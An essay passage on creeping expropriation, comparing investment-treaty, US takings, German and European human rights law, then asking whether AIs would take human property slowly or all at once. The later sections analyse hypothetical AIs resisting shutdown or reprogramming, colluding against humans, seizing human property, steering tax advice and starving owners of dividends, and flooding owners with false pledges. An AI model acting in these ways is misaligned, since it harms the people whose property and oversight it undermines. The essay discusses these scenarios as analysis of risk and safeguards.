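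The starting date can also affect compensation. The treaty in the Ukrainian case required the state to pay what the investment was worth immediately before the expropriatory action, or before it became known. The investor gets 100 if the relevant action is the first measure, but only 11 if it is the 22nd. Dating the breach from the first measure supports the larger sum, although Article 15 does not set compensation.

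An unplanned series of measures can also count as expropriation, so the investor does not have to prove that the state had a plan. The Siemens tribunal held that the test is the effect of the measures rather than the state's intent.

*Siemens* is a weaker precedent for small steps than it seems. The tribunal said that the final decree would have been an expropriation by itself, so it did not have to decide a case in which every measure was minor. The remedy was also slow and ultimately worthless. IISD's *Siemens v. Argentina* (2011) dates the request for arbitration to May 2002 and the award to February 2007. Siemens won about $208 million for the expropriation, according to Legal Wires' *Case Study Siemens A.G. v. The Argentine Republic*, but gave up the award in 2009 after evidence emerged of bribes connected with the contract.

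### How often investors win

The most complete count is in *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. By the end of 2024, investors had alleged indirect expropriation in 570 treaty cases, and tribunals had found it in 74 of the cases that investors won. That is 13 per cent, but the true success rate is higher because many of the 570 cases had settled or were still running. The count doesn't separate creeping expropriation from other indirect kinds, such as a single ruinous regulation. The tribunal in the Ukrainian case remarked that few cases fitted the creeping pattern squarely.

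Some domestic investment laws also offer foreign investors arbitration. CMS's *Investor-State Arbitration under National Investment Laws* reports that when tribunals held the state liable in cases under such laws, they found unlawful expropriation nearly half the time, but this figure includes open seizures.

Investors more often win on a different promise, "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals found a breach of it in 190 of the 280 investor victories for which UNCTAD had details. Many renewable energy cases concerned cuts in the prices that governments had promised to producers. Spain is the best-known losing state, with investors winning 31 of the 43 concluded cases against it. Because fair and equitable treatment does not require near-total loss, it may protect owners from a series of small steps earlier than the rule on expropriation does.

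But the teacher could not use either rule against her own government, because these treaties protect foreign investors. The system is also built for large claims. In the decade to 2024, the median claim was $162 million, and successful claimants have on average received about a quarter of what they asked for.

### American regulatory takings

An American owner can sue her own government. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted since 1922 that a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough.

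The usual test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and the city refused permission because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and the character of the government's action. Under the third factor, a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a rule that adjusts burdens across a whole city. The company lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably.

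Economic impact is the share of a property's value that is lost, so the result depends on what the court counts as the property. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family owned two neighbouring riverside lots and could not sell or build on one of them separately. By the family's figures, that lot was worth about $398,000 as a building plot and $40,000 without the right to build, a loss of 90 per cent. But the two lots together were worth $698,300 under the restriction and $771,000 without it, a loss of 9 per cent. The court ruled against the family. It treated the lots as one parcel because of how state law treated the land, its physical features, and the value that each lot added to the other.

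When restrictions come in a series, courts generally compare the property's value with and without the rule under challenge, so the starting figure already includes the effect of earlier rules. If the 22 measures in the example were American zoning rules, the owner could show a loss of only 10 per cent in each of 22 cases. Courts have rejected claims for far larger losses. In 1915, the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban that reduced the value of a brickyard from $800,000 to $60,000.

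In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court considered bans on building around Lake Tahoe that lasted 32 months in total. It said that a series of rolling bans might, in hindsight, amount to a permanent taking, but it didn't decide that question. It ruled that a temporary ban isn't automatically a taking. Investment tribunals take a similar approach, according to *How Long Is Too Long?*, an article on sanctions. Genuinely temporary measures usually fall outside indirect expropriation, while prolonged ones may become a taking. Hungary's 14-month diversion of pension contributions, taken alone, would probably have passed either test.

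American courts add steps together when the taking is physical. In *United States v. Dickinson* (1947), a government dam gradually flooded a man's land. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to sue over each rise in the water and could wait until the damage had stabilised. Courts have mostly limited this rule to floods and erosion. The reasoning would also suit a slow series of regulations, except that they lack a flood's single cause and may never stop, since a legislature can always pass another rule.

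In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court gave heirs and buyers some protection by holding that a person does not automatically lose the right to challenge a restriction just because it was in force when she acquired the land. Otherwise, a government could avoid challenges by waiting for the owners to die. But the justices disagreed about how much an existing restriction should lower a new owner's reasonable expectations, so the baseline for measuring losses may still fall from one generation to the next.

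The teacher's levy would be outside this law altogether, because the Supreme Court does not treat ordinary taxes as takings.

### Caps on the total tax bill

Germany's Constitutional Court once seemed to limit the combined burden of several taxes. In June 1995, it ruled that a wealth tax must be low enough for owners to pay out of the expected return on their property. It added that the wealth tax and all other taxes on that return should together leave owners with roughly half of it. Lawyers call this the half-share principle.

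At a 5 per cent return, the teacher's $500,000 earns $25,000, so the state could take about $12,500. A levy of 1.5 per cent would take $7,500 of that, leaving only $5,000 for income tax. A finance minister could not avoid the limit by splitting one large tax into several small ones.

The cap would still not fully protect her savings. If prices rise by 3 per cent, she has to reinvest $15,000 to preserve the purchasing power of her savings, but she has only $12,500 left after tax, so she would get poorer even if she spent nothing.

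The half-share principle also had less legal force than it seemed to. The 1995 ruling found the wealth tax unconstitutional because the tax valued land at 1964 prices and shares at current ones. In January 2006, the same court rejected a complaint about income tax and local business tax that together took about 60 per cent of a taxpayer's income. It held that the constitution sets no general numerical ceiling on taxation, and required only that taxes be proportionate and that people with high incomes still have a high income after paying them.

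The European Court of Human Rights has also looked at a taxpayer's total burden. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), a civil servant lost her job after about 30 years, and a new tax took 98 per cent of her severance pay above 3.5 million forints. This amounted to about 52 per cent of the whole payment, when the ordinary income tax rate was 16 per cent. The court found that she had borne an excessive burden with almost no time to prepare, and awarded her €11,000.

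But it set no ceiling and repeated that states have wide discretion over taxes. The Hungarian tax was also large and sudden, so the same reasoning would give less help to someone who had paid a slowly rising levy for decades and had plenty of time to prepare.

| | Investment treaties | US takings law | German constitution | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | A foreign investor whom a treaty protects | The property owner | A taxpayer, usually after the lower courts | Anyone directly affected, after the national courts |
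| Time limit | Varies; some treaties allow three years after the investor learns of the breach and loss | Six years against the federal government, often two or three against a city | One month after the final judgment | Four months after the final national decision (six in 2013) |
| Baseline | The investment before the series | The whole parcel without the challenged rule | The return, in the 1995 ruling | The whole payment and the ordinary tax rate, in *N.K.M.* |
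| Remedy | Compensation | Compensation | The court can strike down the law or set a deadline for changing it | A finding of breach and usually a modest payment |

Investment law comes closest to adding up the steps, but most owners can't use it. The other three, which most owners can use, either treat each measure separately or set no firm total.

Courts have reasonable grounds for not counting every loss together. A court that adds up an owner's losses should also subtract her gains, such as the rise in her land's value when the city builds a railway. It would also have to decide which of hundreds of measures belong to the series. If it set the threshold for compensation low, governments might have to pay owners for ordinary changes in policy.

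### Courts, enforcers and majorities

A rule that counts the steps correctly is useless if the taker controls the court or can overrule it. The Kiowa had a treaty that required their consent, but the Supreme Court let Congress override it.

An owner who wins also needs someone to enforce the judgment. In 2014, an arbitral tribunal awarded the former majority shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, $50 billion, still the largest sum on UNCTAD's list. The tribunal found that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt the company. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent years pursuing its property abroad, which the teacher could hardly do.

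Majorities can also change the rules. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the first version of the 98 per cent tax in October 2010. Orbán's government had a two-thirds majority in parliament. Within weeks, parliament amended the constitution to stop the court from reviewing most tax laws and passed the tax again. The civil servant could still appeal to the European Court only because parliament did not control that court.

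States are also gradually narrowing investment treaties. More than two-thirds of the indirect expropriation clauses in treaties signed between 2021 and 2025 exclude general regulatory measures, the measures a creeping claim would need to include (UNCTAD, 2026). Most new cases rely on treaties from before 2010, which generally lack such limits, so the protection will probably fade slowly.

### Safeguards that need no lawsuit

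Some rules protect owners without any of them going to court. They work by changing what happens if the legislature does nothing.

Indexation raises tax thresholds or payments in line with prices. Since 1977, British law has required this for the main income tax allowance unless Parliament decides otherwise. Freezing the allowance therefore takes a vote, but one vote can freeze it for several years, as the current freeze shows. Indexation also depends on honest reporting of inflation. From 2007, Argentina's statistics office reported inflation far below private estimates, which reduced what the government owed to holders of inflation-linked bonds.

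An expiry date ends a levy unless the legislature renews it. In the example of Anna, Ben and Clara, each owner's losses became the starting point for the next vote. Expiry removes future payments from that starting point, but it does not return what the owners have already paid. It also gives them a known date on which to act together. Germany's wealth tax ended in a similar way. The court gave parliament until the end of 1996 to correct the valuations, parliament did not, and Germany has not collected the tax since.

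But renewal can become a habit. British income tax formally expires every April, and Parliament has renewed it every year since 1842. California's temporary tax on high incomes became indefinite at the third vote.

Supermajority rules make new steps harder to pass. Since 1978, California's legislature has needed two-thirds of each house to raise state taxes. But in the model by Ali and colleagues, an agenda setter needed only three rounds to take everything under a two-thirds rule. A supermajority rule that also applies to repeal can protect a bad levy.

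Combining the last two devices seems more promising. If a levy with no expiry date has a 10 per cent chance of repeal in each parliament, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten parliaments. If it instead needs a two-thirds vote in each parliament to continue, and gets one 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 11 per cent. The drawback is that a minority could also end taxes that most people want and that pay for useful things.

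Company law protects shareholders against dilution in a similar way. British companies that issue new shares for cash must normally offer them first to existing shareholders, in proportion to what each already owns. Shareholders can waive this right with a 75 per cent vote, and in listed companies they routinely do so every year for a limited number of shares, usually on condition that the company sells them close to the market price.

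All these devices need officials who stop collecting a levy when it expires, and whether AIs would keep such rules is a separate question. The devices also leave gaps if owners adopt only one of them. For example, a finance minister who needs two-thirds of the legislature to raise a levy may instead borrow and let inflation reduce the debt, which requires no vote.

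## Would AIs take human property slowly, all at once or not at all?

An expiry date on a levy protects the retired teacher only if officials stop collecting the levy on that date. Human officials usually stop, because courts and voters would object if they didn't. If AIs ran the treasury or owned most of the economy, they would need their own reason to leave her savings alone.

Several writers think AIs would have such a reason even if they cared nothing for humans. Their arguments describe AIs as wanting, fearing and expecting things. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use such words only to describe behaviour, so an AI wants an outcome if it tends to act in ways that bring it about. The other arguments also make sense when read this way.

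### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), compared a future run by robots to a foreign country. If you moved abroad to work, you would look for a place that valued your skills and limited theft and violence, and you wouldn't much care how its people answered surveys about their values. If you moved there to retire, your skills would matter less, but you would still need the residents to respect your property.

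Hanson thought humans would be in the retiree's position once robots became vastly more capable than people. If robots kept the peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves, human savings could buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world. The robots could hardly weaken the law against theft without exposing themselves to theft.

But a shared law against theft doesn't guarantee equal taxes. A British pensioner in Spain is about as safe from burglars as her neighbours are, yet Spanish voters could put a special tax on foreigners' homes without paying it themselves. Hanson mentioned a similar danger in passing when he wrote that people in a democracy with a lot of immigration might worry that the newcomers would "vote to overturn the law under which you prosper".

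### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. He argues that they would then have something to lose if property became insecure, so they might protect human owners as well as each other.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war over it. The proceeds would come to about $3,000 for each of the 340 million or so other Americans. Assadi thinks Americans refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because everyone would wonder who was next. If that alarm reduced property values by 1 per cent, someone with $400,000 of property would lose $4,000, more than their share of the proceeds.

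Assadi's historical evidence is war communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Lenin had predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months, but he abandoned the policy within a few years.

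The confiscations probably caused much of this damage, because peasants who expect soldiers to take their surplus have little reason to grow one. They did not cause all of it, since Russia was also fighting a civil war, soon after losing millions of people in the First World War.

Assadi accepts that AIs might prefer a different arrangement if they could all expect each other to follow it. He considers three.

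1. A single AI might own everything. If it could do without everyone else, it would have no reason to reassure them, and could seize all human property at once. This could follow from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly without needing more chips. Assadi gives that a 5 to 10 per cent chance.
2. AIs that were extremely good at working together might rob everyone else and spare each other. Assadi doubts that they could trust each other so completely. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce the deal, for example, but each would have to worry that another had hidden a back door in it.
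3. AIs might respect property only when another AI owned it. Assadi replies that "AIs against humans" is only one of many possible dividing lines, and that people would make it a more obvious one by denying AIs any rights.

Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if people adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and he works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. The estimates are also for a much worse outcome than the loss of most of the teacher's savings.

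### Trade with humans

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* also argues for letting AIs own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. It argues that under present law, a company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI has a strong incentive to stop the company. On this account, each side does best by defeating the other first, even though both would be better off if they kept the peace.

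A grand treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't prevent violence between them, because nobody would be left to enforce it in court if one side broke it. Small contracts might, because they give both sides a reason to keep trading. If humans supply computing power this month in return for a new medicine, and both sides expect thousands of similar deals, either side would lose all the later deals by turning to violence. Salib and Goldstein think AIs need only the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries. They consider political rights "probably superfluous", and withholding those rights would at least keep AIs from voting for levies themselves.

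However, this argument assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than many people expect, because an AI may be too busy with valuable work to do everything itself. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing chips, and a job that would take it an hour takes a person ten. The AI gains by paying the person $500 to do the job. But if it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would pay a person at most $5 for the job, or 50 cents an hour, which may not buy enough food.

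A rentier can still offer the use of her land and machines. But an AI that took them wouldn't need to pay for their use, so trade gives her less protection than it gives someone whose work is valuable.

### A patient ruler

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain an AI that gave no weight to human welfare. In the model, humans own zinc and the AI wants it. Thompson weakens the humans' position step by step.

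At first, humans can punish theft, but they also lose something by doing so. Their threat is credible only if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it. Thompson notes that people might therefore put up with small thefts, as societies put up with some crime. The teacher made the same calculation when she paid her first levy.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can take their business to a rival AI. Each AI then has a reason to take only a little, so that people stay.

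In the third case, humans can neither punish the AI nor leave. Thompson borrows Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay in power does better by taxing people than by robbing them. Suppose humans produce 100 a year. The AI can take all 100 now, after which they have little reason to work and it gets only 10 a year, or it can take 40 every year. If the AI multiplies each future year's income by a discount factor δ, taxing is better when

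δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that δ must be at least two-thirds. An AI that discounts the future at 4 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.96, so it would tax. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan.

A story Assadi told on AXRP illustrates the same reasoning. After conquering northern China, the Mongols supposedly planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead.

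Finally, Thompson supposes that the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance to produce more.

None of the last three cases helps an owner who produces nothing. Thompson assumes that people keep working because the AI has better uses for its own time. But if AIs run the farms and factories, output doesn't fall when the human owners lose them. The 10 in the example becomes 100, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 60, which is false however patient the AIs are. The AIs then do better by taking everything than by taxing, unless the seizure harms them in some other way. An owner who doesn't work also can't threaten to stop working.

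### Can AIs cut out the idle?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar objection with Assadi. He argued that Alaskans do useful work, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. In a world where humans do nothing useful, AIs could distinguish owners who contribute from owners who don't, so productive AIs would have no reason to worry about their own property. The example of war communism doesn't answer this objection, since much of the damage came from taking the output of people who still had to work.

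Assadi replied that productive AIs will not stay productive. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. When newer models make the A AIs obsolete, the A AIs will be idle but still own what they have earned, just like the humans. If the rule is that idle owners lose their property, the A AIs will lose theirs next, then the B AIs. Even the C AIs may be unsure whether something better will replace them.

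This is a good reply if old AIs survive as separate owners, but not if each AI is upgraded in place or hands its property to a successor with the same goals, because then no AI expects to be an idle owner. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to accept improvements, whereas nobody designed the human brain for it.

Even AIs that never became obsolete might depend on other AIs that could. Filan and Assadi discussed a world where the strongest AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike, demand higher pay or even threaten to destroy the computers they ran on, which would leave nothing to steal. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could fill captured computers with copies of themselves, a temptation that human conquerors lack.

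In *Dos Capital* (January 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks AIs could respect each other's property but not humans'. If AIs are allowed to own capital, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it anyway, because they will invest it better than people can. If humans aren't losing their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs to join together at some point to take it. He thinks this has often happened to groups that had a lot of wealth but little power.

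Mowshowitz doesn't explain how AIs would combine, while Assadi gives specific reasons why it would be hard. But they wouldn't all have to combine at the start. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying some expropriation, and that once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent.

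Other AIs might stop an AI from taking human property. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans own and AIs run, and argue that the companies that profit from trade would act together against any company that broke the law. That seems plausible for a robbery, but a properly passed levy breaks no law, so it would not signal to them that they should act.

### Does the fear protect against small takings?

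Most of these arguments are about open and total seizure. When Filan asked about partial expropriation, Assadi agreed that it could be economically rational, though not necessarily just. He gave the example of Thomas Jefferson's plan to shift American Indian tribes from hunting to modern farming. Assadi said they would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the government could obtain the rest through partly forced sales. A partial taking could leave owners with very little of their original property, even if they were paid something for it.

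Whether fear of being next would stop AIs from taking human property slowly depends on how much alarm each small taking causes. Suppose the strongest AIs pay weaker ones 40 a year for their work, and human property yields 5 a year. If the strongest seize all of it at once, the weaker ones fear for their own property and demand 20 per cent more pay. The raise costs the strongest 8 a year, 3 more than the property yields.

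Suppose they take a tenth of the human property, which yields 0.5 a year. If the alarm is also a tenth as great, pay rises by 2 per cent, which costs them 0.8, so the small taking isn't worthwhile either. But if the weaker AIs barely react and pay rises by 0.5 per cent, the cost is 0.2. Ten takings on those terms would transfer everything, for a gain of 5 a year and a cost of 2.

Human owners seem to react in the second way. Assadi himself calls Nordic property rights "extremely secure", although Nordic governments collect around two-fifths of national output in tax. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly 20 per cent of their income to support old people. He argues that they do so because emigrating or breaking the law would be worse, not out of love for elderly strangers. They might well leave if the share rose to 99 per cent.

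Patel uses this to argue that AIs would put up with moderate taxes to support humans, as long as people didn't treat them too badly. The same tolerance could work against humans if AIs set the taxes. The support could also shrink slowly. Someone who receives 20 per cent of AI income this year, 19 per cent the next and 18 per cent the year after loses a little each time without anyone taking her property.

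The heavy taxes people already pay are imperfect evidence, however, because taxpayers get schools and pensions in return and can vote against the government. AIs might draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a tax that fell only on owners who couldn't vote and got nothing in return.

AIs may also be less likely than people to accept a series of small takings. Anna, Ben and Clara kept approving them because they looked only one vote ahead. An AI that saw humans losing 2 per cent a year could work out that 64 per cent would be gone in 50 years, and consider whether the same would happen to it. If AIs reacted to the projected total instead of the latest step, taking property in small steps would do almost nothing to reduce their resistance, however well it worked on the human owners. Capable AIs might then protect idle owners for much the same reason that voters protect each other in some of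 the models, because a poor neighbour is dangerous.

### Taxes that only idle owners can't pay

A taker could avoid much of this alarm by choosing a tax that working AIs could easily afford. A land tax could charge the teacher as if her flat held the several hundred server racks that would fit in it. A tax on matter could even charge her for the atoms in her body. AIs would face the same rates, but they would earn enough from their land and atoms to pay. Since the law wouldn't mention humans, no AI would see a category of owners lose its rights.

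An AI finance ministry with no wish to rob anyone could sincerely recommend such a tax because it moves scarce resources to whoever uses them most productively. Some human proposals already have a similar bias. Mowshowitz notes that the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested paying for redistribution by taxing health care and desirable places to live. These taxes would fall almost entirely on humans.

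AIs might not raise such a tax beyond what people can pay. If the teacher owns shares in the companies that bid up the price of land, her income may rise with her tax bill. A group that would gain from taking property also may not organise to do it. Americans have not taxed the Amish off their farms, although somebody else could probably use the land more profitably. An AI that expected to become obsolete would also have to consider how it would pay the tax in retirement.

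AIs would still have to get the tax adopted. If they couldn't vote, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, they would have to work through human politicians, who might depend on AI companies for revenue and on AI advisers for help with budgets. Each adviser could recommend whichever tax raised the most money with the fewest complaints, and the combined taxes would fall on people who had stopped earning, even if no AI intended that.

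Inside a company, AIs might not need politicians to take human property. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their company's resources carefully, because the managers need those resources for their own goals. That gives the managers an equally good reason to keep dividends to the company's human owners small. They could pay out half the profits this year and a little less every year after that, while the owners kept every share.

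Arbel and colleagues also propose a public register of what each AI agent may do, such as make commitments of up to $10,000. A transaction beyond those limits would fail an automatic check. Shareholders could presumably use such a register to stop managers from issuing new shares without their consent. It would not help much with dividends, because there is no transaction to check when managers choose not to pay them.

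### Is the slow story consistent?

An AI that could safely take everything today would have no reason to spend 50 years on it. Taking property slowly makes sense only if humans could make an open seizure risky for the AI. But humans that strong may also be able to get the levies repealed.

People could easily be capable of retaliating against an open seizure but bad at repealing a levy. This isn't contradictory, because retaliation and repeal may take different kinds of strength. An open seizure could harm the AIs behind it even if nobody organised resistance. Technicians might stop turning up for work, some people might attack data centres, and weaker AIs might demand more pay. To repeal a levy, millions of people have to agree that one dull measure among many is worth their time.

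It is harder to explain why this balance would last. Suppose human property is worth 100 to the taker, and seizing it openly would cost 150. The taker starts by taking 2 per cent of what remains each year. If the cost of a seizure also falls by 2 per cent a year, because human power shrinks in line with human wealth, a seizure never becomes worthwhile and the small steps can go on indefinitely. If the cost falls by 5 per cent a year, it drops below the value of the remaining property after about 13 years. The taker can then seize the remaining 77 all at once, so most of the loss would come from a single open seizure.

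If humans keep enough power to deter a seizure for only ten years, annual steps of 2 per cent will take just 18 per cent of their property. Taking 90 per cent in that time would require about 21 per cent a year, which is too much to count as a small step. Fast progress in AI therefore makes incremental expropriation less likely and a sudden taking more likely. Slow progress gives small steps more time to add up, but it also gives people and AIs more time to become part of the same system of property, which Assadi thinks would protect humans.

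Kulveit and colleagues describe how the period might end. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour and thought. They argue that the second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. Even brutal states have depended on their people, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, this dependence would no longer constrain states.

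A general tax strike would ruin a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing what people earn and spend. If that figure fell to 5 per cent, the government could ignore the strike, and if machines also did the work of the police and the army, it could enforce the tax without anyone's help. This could happen even if elections continued. A reader replied to Patel that examples of groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power "seem rare or nonexistent", and mentioned the European aristocracy.

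The samurai lost their stipends once the government no longer needed them to fight. Owners in an AI economy might likewise find warning signs in the state's accounts and payroll rather than in the size of this year's levy.

After that point, the taker might not seize what was left. Human property could by then be such a small part of the economy that taking it would hardly be worth alarming the AIs even slightly. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort in such a rich world, if whoever was in control wanted that. This would be close to Hanson's comfortable retirement, but it would depend on the goodwill or indifference of others, and people could not insist on it.

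### Would AI help owners resist?

Owners would have AI too, and it could remove several of the obstacles that have kept them from resisting. An assistant could read 30 years of the teacher's bank statements, adjust them for inflation, estimate the effect of each levy and rule, and show her the total. It could also explain to each of her neighbours how 20 separate measures had affected their savings, which would take a human volunteer years.

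AI could also make it cheaper to challenge a levy in court. The owner with $200,000 paid her 1 per cent levies because resisting each one would have cost $3,000. If an AI lawyer could bring the case for $100, she would fight any levy that took more than 0.05 per cent of her property. Fifty levies below that limit would take less than 3 per cent in total.

But cheap legal work would also help the taker. A regulator with AI drafters could issue 100 rules a year, each costing the owner about $80. She would lose nearly 4 per cent a year, and no single rule would be worth a $100 lawsuit. She would need to challenge all the rules together, which most courts don't allow.

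AI could also help a taker judge how much each person would put up with. A taker who had to ask everyone for the same amount could collect at most $2.5 million a year from the 900 owners who could leave at a cost of $1,000 to $10,000. If he knew each owner's limit and asked for just under it, he would collect almost $5 million and nobody would leave. Tax laws usually apply the same rates to everyone in the same position, but banks, insurers and landlords can often charge different customers different prices.

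Better prediction could make the taking faster. The taker in Gieczewski's model goes slowly because he can't predict how owners will react, so AI that predicted their reactions could let him immediately take as much as they would tolerate.

Persuasion is harder to assess because both sides would use it. A government could tell pensioners that a levy pays for their care and tell landlords that it replaces something worse, choosing the words most likely to persuade each group. A savers' association could use the same methods to turn both groups against the levy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior", which would make it harder for people to act together. The side with more money can usually send more messages, and a series of takings makes that side richer and the owners poorer every year.

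The taker may not need to change anyone's mind. Promises to resist helped the students in Cason and Mui's experiments, but they would help the teacher much less if she couldn't tell whether the 10,000 neighbours who have pledged to join her tax strike are real. A taker could send her many false pledges and let the strike fail, or send false messages in which neighbours say they have decided to pay. Reliable proof of who is a person, and of who is behind each AI, would therefore help owners at least as much as better arguments would. The register that Arbel and colleagues propose would supply part of this proof by linking every registered AI's actions to a human owner.

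If the teacher's AI assistant comes from a company that gains from the levy, it may add up her losses correctly and still advise her that they aren't worth contesting. She can check the sum with a calculator or a rival assistant. It is much harder to check advice about whether other people will join her, which is what she most needs to know before she refuses to pay.
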